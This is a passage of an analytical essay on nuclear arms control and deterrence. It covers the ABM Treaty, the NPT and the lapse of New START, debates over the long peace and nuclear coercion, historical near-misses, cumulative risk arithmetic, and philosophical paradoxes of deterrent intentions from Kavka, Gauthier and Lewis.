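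The early arms controllers' theory implied that the United States should want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack, though they rarely said so. Jervis notes that safe forces on both sides also make it harder to threaten nuclear war on behalf of an ally. Glenn Snyder, a political scientist, called this the "stability–instability paradox", and Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept that much crisis stability. Jervis answered with Schelling's point that a small war could still escalate uncontrollably. Arms control could remove the reward for a deliberate first strike, but extended deterrence still depended on some chance that leaders would lose control.

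### Why limit defenses?

On May 26, 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty*. In Article I, each country promised not to build a missile defense of its national territory. Each could still defend two small areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*.

The case for forbidding a government to protect its people from missiles is that an imperfect defense works best for the side that strikes first. Suppose B has 1,000 warheads, and A has missiles with ten warheads each and a defense that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If B attacks with everything, 100 warheads get through and A is ruined. If A attacks first and leaves B only 40 warheads to fire back, four get through. B would therefore see A's defense as preparation for an attack, and would probably build more warheads to overwhelm it.

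The United States had already added warheads on a large scale, putting several on each missile partly to get past Soviet defenses. An essay in The New York Review of Books called the fear of a vast Soviet defense system a "false alarm". Soviet leaders first rejected limits on defenses but accepted the idea by the early 1970s. Scientists who discussed the problem at the Pugwash conferences helped persuade them.

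The American government signed the treaty partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, as well as for stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the arguments inside Nixon's administration. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird believed that the United States was better at missile defense technology and wanted a dozen sites. In 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and only the vice president's vote saved it. Laird then supported strict limits, because they would hold the Soviet Union to the level of defenses that Congress was willing to fund for the United States. When Congress seemed likely to fund more sites, his department asked for an agreement that allowed the United States four and the Soviet Union one. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

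The final Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set equal limits on the United States and the Soviet Union, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his allies kept the right to do research and a clause that let either country withdraw. President George W. Bush used that clause to withdraw in 2002. The treaty protected a common interest, but some of the officials behind it also saw it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until the United States was ready to compete.

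The agreement on offensive weapons signed the same day had a more serious flaw. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that the treaties of the 1970s limited missile launchers but not warheads. Both governments replaced single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several, which did more than any other change to reward striking first. Together they more than doubled their long-range warheads during the decade.

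### Hostages, players and shields

Fred Iklé, a former RAND analyst who became head of the American arms control agency in 1973, attacked this way of thinking that year in the article "Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?" He objected to three assumptions: that retaliation had to be immediate, that it had to kill a large part of the Soviet population, and that the United States should guarantee the Soviet Union the same ability. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), he wrote that "assured genocide" would be a more honest name for assured destruction. He compared the method to "the mass killing of hostages" and proposed missile defense as one remedy.

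Panofsky replied in "The Mutual-Hostage Relationship Between America and Russia". He accepted the word "hostage" but said that the relationship was a fact that no strategy could change. He argued that nuclear weapons were so destructive, and so hard to stop, that each population would be at the other government's mercy whatever targets the planners chose.

Panofsky had the better argument about defenses, since an enemy could add warheads more easily than the defender could stop them all. But Iklé was also criticizing policies that vulnerability did not force on governments, such as keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes and deciding how many weapons to buy by estimating how many civilians they would kill.

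Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks for over a decade. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the superpowers of making proposals they knew the other side would refuse, and of agreeing only to limits that left their own plans alone. In her view, they were rivals who shared an interest in staying far ahead of everyone else. The 1972 limits on launchers fit her account well, but the ABM Treaty fits it less well because U.S. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had to give up a system he badly wanted.

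In a televised speech in March 1983, President Reagan asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but admitted that defenses combined with offensive missiles could look aggressive. His government then started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense research program that included weapons in space. In October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine the missile defense program to laboratories and Reagan refused.

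### Did stability make the cuts possible?

The best reply to these critics is that the world's total nuclear arsenal has shrunk by 83% since its peak in 1986. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range forces deeply. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), the limits on missile defenses helped make these reductions possible. This is plausible because a government needs fewer missiles to retaliate if it does not have to overwhelm a large defense.

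The timing gives this argument only moderate support. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing for 14 years after the ABM Treaty, and the cuts began after Gorbachev took power. Jervis attributes the success of arms control in those years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union, as Bull's theory would predict. Many short-range weapons were also withdrawn without a treaty, after the American and Soviet governments made parallel promises in 1991.

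The record after 2002 is also mixed. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Yet both arsenals continued to shrink, and in 2010 the two governments signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Stability probably helped leaders who already wanted cuts agree on them, but it did not make leaders want them.

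The same reasoning also discourages governments from cutting too far. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and A secretly builds 30 more. If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, B still has about 195 left. Now suppose a treaty has reduced both sides to 20, and A again hides 30. A can fire two missiles at every silo, leave B with fewer than one missile on average, and keep ten in reserve. At low numbers, a small amount of cheating could decide a war. Submarines and better inspections would allow lower limits, but anyone who judges a treaty by whether retaliation remains certain will always find a number below which further cuts seem too dangerous.

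Russia and the United States still deploy about 3,570 warheads between them, not far below the 4,400 in the worst famine scenario. Cuts since 1986 have made the largest possible war much smaller, but perhaps not small enough to spare the countries outside it.

### What does Article VI require?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, promised states without nuclear weapons more than stability. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment in Article VI that all parties will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union cited this obligation in the preamble to the ABM Treaty, so they presented that treaty,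 which kept their populations vulnerable to attack, as a step toward disarmament.

The nuclear-weapon states generally read Article VI of the NPT as a duty to negotiate, with no deadline, and say progress depends on security conditions. They can add that the same sentence calls for a treaty on general disarmament, which involves every country. Many other states say the duty includes reaching a result. In 1996, the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. At the 2000 NPT conference, the five nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

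The court's reading explains the bargain better, because countries would have had little reason to give up a weapon forever in exchange for talks that never had to succeed. But neither the court's opinion nor the promise of 2000 set a date for disarmament, and nobody can force the five nuclear-weapon states to comply.

### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, although it said it would respect the treaty's limits. Putin had offered to keep to those limits for another year. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, published in February, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake agreement to keep to the limits for six months while the two sides talked. They pointed out that the agreement had no inspections or agreed definitions, so neither government could be sure what the other was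 doing. They expected some American submarines to go to sea with more warheads.

President Trump turned down Putin's offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the failure to extend New START on the American wish to use its ability to expand its forces quickly (Sputnik, *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Russian officials have an interest in blaming Washington, and their own government had stopped cooperating with inspectors years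 before. The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at Shenzhen in November, but negotiations had not begun by December.

Including China in arms control is reasonable in principle, since it is expanding its arsenal quickly, but it makes agreeing on equal numbers much harder. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States, the only solution is for China to have none. The three countries could avoid this problem by asking how many weapons each needs to retaliate, as the first arms controllers did, but American policy has moved away from that approach. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) contrasts the arms controllers of the 1960s with later thinkers who prefer flexibility and freedom of action to predictable limits.

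The lapse also made it harder for the nuclear-weapon states to defend their record under Article VI. Even if the article requires only negotiations, Russia and the United States were not holding any when the NPT review conference opened in New York in late April.

Yet the conference failed mainly over Iran. After four weeks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus. He said there were difficulties with more than one section, but that a very important difficulty was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told reporters that the American delegation insisted on this wording. Iran refused it and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had been dropped, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference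 Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

This was the third NPT review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement because of a dispute over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's obligations still apply without an agreed document. But states without nuclear weapons use the conferences to press the treaty's five nuclear-armed members for specific promises, and they have not obtained any there since 2010.

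## Has nuclear deterrence kept the peace, and at what risk?

No two great powers have fought a general war since 1945. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, but China had no nuclear weapons then, and the war stayed on the peninsula. Defenders of deterrence attribute much of this peace to nuclear weapons. If they are right, a strategy that governments adopted in their own national interests may have protected humanity better than any disarmament treaty. But the same weapons also create some chance each year of a war far worse than the Second World War, and nobody knows how large that chance is.

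### The long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period "the long peace" in 1986. He credited nuclear weapons, but also the simple division of power between two states and the satellites that let each watch the other. Diskaya writes in *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* that Waltz, a political scientist, also pointed to both the bomb and the shift from several great powers to two.

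Before 1945, leaders who started a war could hope to win it with bearable losses, and many were wrong. Nuclear weapons make that mistake much harder to make. A leader can see that losing ten cities would outweigh almost any gain without comparing armies or judging the enemy's generals. In 1983, a group of Harvard scholars called this the "crystal ball effect", reasoning that the leaders of 1914 would hardly have gone to war if they could have seen the Europe of 1918.

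Deterrence may also have prevented nuclear war. A third world war that began without nuclear weapons might not have ended without them, because the United States built the first ones in about three years during the Second World War. Any industrial state in a long and desperate war would have had the same reason to try.

John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (1988) that the peace would have held without them. In his view, the two superpowers had won the Second World War and were fairly content with the result, everyone remembered how destructive it had been, and Soviet leaders knew that American industry could outproduce theirs. He compared a conventional world war to a jump from a fifth-floor window and a nuclear one to a jump from the fiftieth floor, because the higher jump is more frightening but anyone who values their life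 will avoid both.

Robert Jervis replied that nuclear war differs from conventional war in more than the amount of destruction. Both sides in a nuclear war would be devastated within hours, whoever was winning. A conventional war can leave one side better off. The United States lost about 400,000 people in the Second World War but ended it richer and more powerful.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine counts against Mueller's argument, since the memory of 1945 did not prevent another large war in Europe. Yet Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, observed that NATO had not joined the fighting and Russia had not attacked NATO targets. Deterrence explains that restraint better than a general distaste for war.

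The long peace could also be luck. Great-power wars have averaged about two per century in the modern era, according to Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is

e^(−0.02 × 81) ≈ 20%.

So the length of the peace is weak evidence that anything changed. The case for deterrence rests more on how leaders behaved in particular crises, when many plainly feared nuclear war.

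Deterrence has also failed to prevent smaller wars. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested theirs. They fought again in 2025, and Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) calls that conflict the first large-scale air, missile and drone combat between nuclear-armed states.

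### Do nuclear weapons win disputes?

Governments can use a nuclear arsenal to prevent an attack. They might also use it to get their way, but the statistical evidence on this conflicts.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 compellent threats of force made between 1918 and 2001, involving 242 pairs of challenger and target. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, adds that having more nuclear weapons than the target did not make threats more successful either, and that nuclear states were no more willing to escalate.

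Their explanation is that a state cannot use a nuclear weapon to capture a city without wrecking it, that using one would bring isolation and sanctions, and that a challenger's survival is rarely at stake. China had nuclear weapons but could not get Vietnam out of Cambodia in 1979, and the United States, despite its own arsenal, had to go to war to get Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, describes the superior state as "over ten times more likely" to achieve its basic goals.

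Kroenig's reasoning builds on the balance of resolve. If states A and B each value a province at 30 and would lose 1,000 in a war, neither will accept a risk of war above 3%, and A has no leverage. If A's larger arsenal could destroy enough of B's missiles to cut A's loss to 600, A's limit would rise to 5%. A could then make B back down by creating a risk between 3% and 5%.

The two studies differ partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with all others and look at whether the target complied, while Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another and looks at which side won, whether or not anyone made a demand. His cases come from an older database, International Crisis Behavior, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The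 database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviet government had denounced the operation, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union.

Kroenig (2013) answered that Sechser's data were new and gave strange results. In 10 of 29 statistical models in the online appendix, nuclear-armed challengers were significantly less likely to succeed. Kroenig noted that Sechser and Fuhrmann had already ruled out one possible explanation, that weak states make threats only when they expect to win. He concluded that the coding must favor weak states.

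Kroenig's finding has a weaker basis than theirs. His 52 pairings come from 20 crises, so they are not independent tests, and one unusual crisis can supply several of them. Higgins and colleagues reanalyzed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold under reasonable changes to the coding or the model. Still, nuclear threats sometimes succeed. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, and they expect a large advantage to help when the two sides had not taken it into account before the crisis began.

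None of these studies can show how often deterrence works, because an attack that a government never considered leaves no crisis to count. They also miss some of what a state can gain without making a demand. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* points out that a nuclear-armed state may take territory, as Russia did in Ukraine, and rely on fear of escalation to discourage resistance. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right about explicit threats, though, the main benefit of a nuclear arsenal is defensive. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) concludes that advocates of superiority are trying to extract concessions with weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe.

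### A submarine, a satellite and a research rocket

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signaling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. In other accounts, the captain did not go that far.

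On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported a real attack, his warning would have reached people who could order a launch.

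In January 1995, Russian radar picked up a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government in advance, but the message had not reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear strike. The alarm ended within minutes, and specialists disagree about how seriously the Russian command took it.

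Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, thinks analysts have been reluctant to admit how much luck contributed to such outcomes. Rendall, who draws on his work, explains this reluctance by comparing deterrence to flying. Passengers who land safely credit the pilot and the engineers rather than luck. But some planes crash despite good pilots and engineers, so every safe landing also depends partly on luck.

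Marc Trachtenberg's work on the First World War supports a more reassuring view. He argued that the idea of a war nobody chose depends very heavily on one case, the crisis of July 1914, and that the usual account of it is wrong. In his account, Germany's leaders could still decide whether to go to war, despite military timetables. After weeks of strain, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg stopped trying to prevent the war, which Trachtenberg calls an "abdication of control". Other historians and political scientists dispute his account. Trachtenberg also warned that talk of events running out of control lets politicians escape responsibility.

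The three incidents fit Trachtenberg's argument in that each left somebody with a choice. But a leader who gives up on peace because war seems inevitable is also dangerous, and a nuclear crisis might leave minutes for that decision instead of weeks. Luck may also have affected who made the choice, since Petrov reportedly was not due to work that night and Arkhipov could have sailed on another submarine.

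It is also hard to tell how dangerous these incidents were from the fact that they ended well. If each had a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war, the world would still have had about a 51% chance of getting through all three without one (0.8³).

### How small yearly risks add up

If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of at least one within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The second column of the table gives the probability, at each level of risk, that nuclear-armed states would go 77 years without fighting a nuclear war with each other, as they have since the Soviet Union's first test.

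| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | War within 20 years | War within 100 years | War within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 46% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

The decades without nuclear war make a yearly risk of 3% look doubtful, but they do little to distinguish between lower risks. Such a record is only twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%, although the two imply very different chances of nuclear war in the future.

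Rendall notes that Waltz thought the risk was almost zero. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, answered that internal politics would push some states into reckless policies, particularly new nuclear states under military influence. Rendall thinks the yearly risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and cites a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, published a more explicit estimate in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off another crisis like the Cuban one, and gave each a one-in-three chance of doing so. He then put the chance that such a crisis would lead to nuclear use at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this would grow into a full-scale war at 10% to 50%. Multiplying the steps gives

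0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and both depend on guesses about events that have never happened. Surveys also rely on such guesses. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 1%. Those answers imply yearly risks of about 0.25% and 0.05%.

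Estimates made during crises are much higher. Bunn reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. That estimate covered any nuclear use, and the threat to Crimea did not arise. But it suggests that a steady yearly risk is a simplification, and that most of the danger may come during a few weeks of crisis.

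Rendall concludes that nuclear war is inevitable if states rely on deterrence forever. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, but not if the risk keeps falling. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of nuclear war ever occurring would be about 18%. Governments would have to keep reducing the risk for a very long time, and with New START gone and arsenals growing, they are not doing so now.

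### Peace now, costs later

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, published online January 2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why states keep relying on nuclear deterrence when they expect it to fail eventually.

Rendall's answer is partly about timing. During the 1940s debate over international control, people still disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity. By the time the danger was widely understood, governments had built alliances and armed forces around the weapons, which made the weapons hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know what it will do.

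Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive. Rendall argues that the people alive now get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and later generations. The same may be true for each generation in turn, until the one that has the war. He thinks that climate engineering, and possibly artificial intelligence, could become entrenched in the same way.

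He does not think the public makes this trade consciously. In two surveys from 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50%, yet few people treat nuclear war as the country's most pressing problem. When researchers in the 1980s asked why, the most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were already problems. Politicians with only a few years in office have the same reason to wait. *False Twins*, an article comparing deterrence with climate change, argues that this kind of injustice is especially hard to recognize. One reason may be that deterrence can look harmless until it fails, whereas scientists can measure the warming that carbon emissions cause.

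Rendall's argument works best if the yearly risk is low. At 0.1%, the chance of war in the next 40 years is only 4%, so nearly all the danger lies beyond the lives of most adults today. At 1%, the chance is 33%, and people who support deterrence bear much of the risk themselves, so they may be misjudging their own interests as well as being unfair to their descendants.

Rendall also says that nuclear weapons are a bad bargain once all generations count. A rough calculation can test this. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be two great-power wars a century, each as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people. That is an average of 1.4 million deaths a year. Suppose also that deterrence prevents all of these wars, which is generous to it. It then saves lives on average only if

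p × deaths in a nuclear war < 1.4 million.

For deterrence to have been worth the risk, the yearly chance of nuclear war would have to be below about 0.4% if the war killed 360 million people, the direct deaths in the worst of Xia's scenarios. If the famine killed more than 5 billion, it would have to be below about 0.025%. Hellman's range extends from just under the lower threshold to just over the higher one, so existing estimates cannot settle the question. The calculation also leaves out harm to people born later, which is Rendall's main concern.

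### Would a disarmed world be safer?

Defenders of deterrence can answer that Rendall has counted the risks of keeping nuclear weapons but not the risks of giving them up. Great-power war might return, and governments would still know how to build a bomb. In 2009, Schelling described a disarmed world in which a dozen countries had plans to rebuild their weapons quickly and to seize or destroy their rivals' facilities. Any serious crisis could start a race to rearm, and the first country to succeed might launch a nuclear attack.

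Suppose two great-power wars a century did return, and a quarter of them ended with someone building and using nuclear weapons. The yearly risk of nuclear war would be

2% × 25% = 0.5%,

which is as high as the top of Hellman's range for today's world. But the weapons would be few. If such a war used 100 small bombs, like the smallest case in the famine study, it would kill about 280 million people, mostly through hunger. Adding the conventional wars, the disarmed world would lose an average of 2.8 million people a year. Deterrence would do worse than that if its yearly risk of a war killing more than 5 billion were above about 0.05%. If the famine estimates are much too high and only direct deaths count, deterrence would do worse only above about 0.4%.

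The risk of rearmament is a serious objection to disarmament, but it does not show that deterrence is safer. That depends largely on how much soot a nuclear war would produce and on whether great-power wars would be as frequent in a disarmed world as they were before nuclear weapons. If Mueller is right, they would be less frequent.

Another question is how states would reach abolition. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, observes that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but have "almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". She expects progress when another weapon does the same job better. Rendall thinks an international government with the power to enforce disarmament could make it work, but that states value their sovereignty more than disarmament. Given the failure of the 1946 plan, neither view offers much hope of early abolition.

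Rendall's own proposals are more modest. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (2007), he recommended that Britain and France consider disarming, that Russia and the United States make deep cuts, and that no new state acquire the bomb. He expected small arsenals to deter as well as large ones. That may be too confident, because cheating matters much more when arsenals are small.

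But he also argued that people who believe that deterrence works and that there will always be wars should want deep cuts, even if these make war somewhat more likely. If a nuclear war is going to happen eventually, the death toll will depend heavily on how many weapons exist at the time. In Xia's estimates, a war with 250 small weapons kills slightly less than a fifth as many people as one with 4,400 larger ones. Cutting arsenals to that level would reduce the expected deaths unless it made war more than five times as likely.

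## Can it be right to threaten mass killing in order to prevent it?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a country that sincerely intends to devastate its enemy if the enemy attacks first. If the enemy believes this and never attacks, the country has prevented a war and killed nobody, but its leaders have spent years intending to kill millions of innocent people. Many philosophers and theologians think it is wrong to intend this, even if doing so prevents war. Kavka thought it could be right, but only if we give up some common beliefs about how good people act.

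### Right to intend, wrong to do

Kavka's argument applies to what he called a special deterrent situation, which has four conditions:

- the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack
- this intention would very likely prevent the attack
- the attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack or less
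- if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka expected real examples to be rare, because a bluff would usually work just as well. But he noted that writers on strategy often say nuclear deterrence works only if the defender intends to carry out the threat.

Suppose that an attack by B would kill 100 million people in A, and that A's retaliation would kill 100 million people in B without saving anyone. The chance of an attack is 10% if A does not intend to retaliate and 1% if it does. The expected deaths are

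- without the intention: 10% × 100 million = 10 million
- with the intention: 1% × 200 million = 2 million.

A's leaders should therefore form the intention to retaliate. But if B attacks anyway, retaliation would only add 100 million deaths, so they should not retaliate. Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to do.

The wrongful intentions principle holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. In ordinary life this seems obvious. Someone who intends to kill a neighbor at the next insult is a bad person even if the neighbor stays polite. Kavka thought deterrent intentions were an exception, because people form them hoping never to act on them and because they can change what an opponent does. Claire Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* similarly argues that a commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation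 even though carrying it out would usually be wrong.

Kavka assumed that people should do whatever has the best expected results, but only in cases where failing to do so would probably lead to vast harm and serious injustice, and where the agent runs at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Critics can object to the last condition because a 1% risk of killing 100 million people, though small as a probability, amounts to a million expected deaths.

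### Why a good leader could not form the intention

Kavka explained the next difficulty most clearly in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account before it is time to drink. You are free to change your mind afterward.

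You would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and you cannot intend to do something you expect to decide against. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend at will, just as they cannot believe at will. An intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself, and here you only have reasons to form the intention.

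A good leader in a special deterrent situation likewise has excellent reasons to intend to retaliate but none to do it. A leader who is both rational and good therefore cannot form the intention, although a vengeful leader can. Kavka's second paradox is that being good can prevent someone from doing the right thing.

Kavka's third paradox is that a good leader may have a duty to become morally worse. The leader might go through some kind of re-education, hoping to come out caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. It could also be wrong for a leader who is already vengeful to reform. Kavka compared a leader who refuses to become corrupt and lets the disaster happen, one who succeeds in becoming corrupt, and one who sincerely tries but fails. He suspected that we would most admire the one who tries and fails.

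Real governments can use tricks that the billionaire's contract rules out. They can choose officers who will obey a launch order, or build a machine like the one Kahn imagined. Either method makes the threat believable without changing the leader's character, but the leader still knowingly sets up a system that may carry out a massacre.

### If the threat is rational, is the retaliation?

In 1984, the Canadian-American philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his reasoning as follows. A rational person cannot intend to do something irrational. It is rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention makes an attack less likely. So retaliation must be rational too, even when it does nothing but harm.

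Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, reversed this argument. He reasoned that once the enemy has attacked, the most useful policy is not to retaliate, so retaliation would be irrational. If a rational person cannot intend something irrational, the original intention to retaliate was irrational too.

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) argued that forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are separate acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. He also thought that an officer who protects the country by being ready to commit a massacre is a "strange mixture of good and evil", and that only someone who believes in a last judgment needs a single verdict on such a person.

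Gauthier later changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Suppose harvesting together would save you and your neighbor work, so you promise to help with your neighbor's crops next week if your neighbor helps with yours today. Keeping the promise takes some work, but you are still better off than if you had never made it. Suppose you also share the upkeep of a lane, and you threaten to let it fall into ruin if your neighbor stops helping. If your neighbor stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep the promise but not to carry out the threat.

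He made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A company that always punishes competitors for cutting prices may lose money once and still gain overall. But no gains from such a policy could make up for a threat that brought utter disaster on the person who made it. He called this an "apocalyptic threat" and concluded that a rational person who understood it could not sincerely make it.

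The table compares these views with that of Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher and former priest. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), he argued that nuclear retaliation would be both immoral and against a country's own interests. Gauthier wrote about rationality and Kenny mainly about morality, but Lewis pointed out that the two coincide when the aim is good and the stakes are high enough.

| | Should a country intend to retaliate? | Should it retaliate after an attack? |
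|---|---|---|
| Kenny | No | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes |
| Kavka and Lewis, in a special deterrent situation | Yes | No |
| Gauthier in 1994, for an apocalyptic threat | A rational leader cannot | No |

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, observes a strange result of Gauthier's later view. The people who most want to prevent harm cannot deter it, because they hate harm too much to threaten it sincerely. MacIntosh proposes that they change what they want, which comes close to Kavka's self-corruption. But Gauthier was probably right about retaliation itself. Once a threat has failed, the fact that it would have been useful if it had worked is a poor reason to kill 100 million people.

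### Would a president know that retaliation was useless?

Lewis enjoyed the paradox but thought it had nothing to do with real American policy. After a large attack, a president would not know how many Americans were still alive, how many missiles the enemy had left, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. So the president could never knowingly choose useless revenge. Lewis thought American leaders should intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it was right at the time. He believed this would easily deter the Soviet Union, because even a counterattack aimed only at unfired missiles would do terrible damage.

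This standard is sensible, but governments may not have been prepared to follow it. The Joint Chiefs had warned Kennedy against partial attacks, and Lewis knew that later plans still included "massive attack options". He replied that planners write many plans nobody intends to use. But a president with a few minutes to decide would have to choose from the existing plans.

Uncertainty might also deter an enemy even if the state making the threat has no clear intention to retaliate. Supporters of "existential deterrence" think the weapons' existence is frightening enough to deter, because nobody can be sure what would happen in a war. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) argues that only a theory of this kind can more or less save the rationality of deterrence, but he also calls the result an "ethical abomination".

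### The absolutists and the bluff

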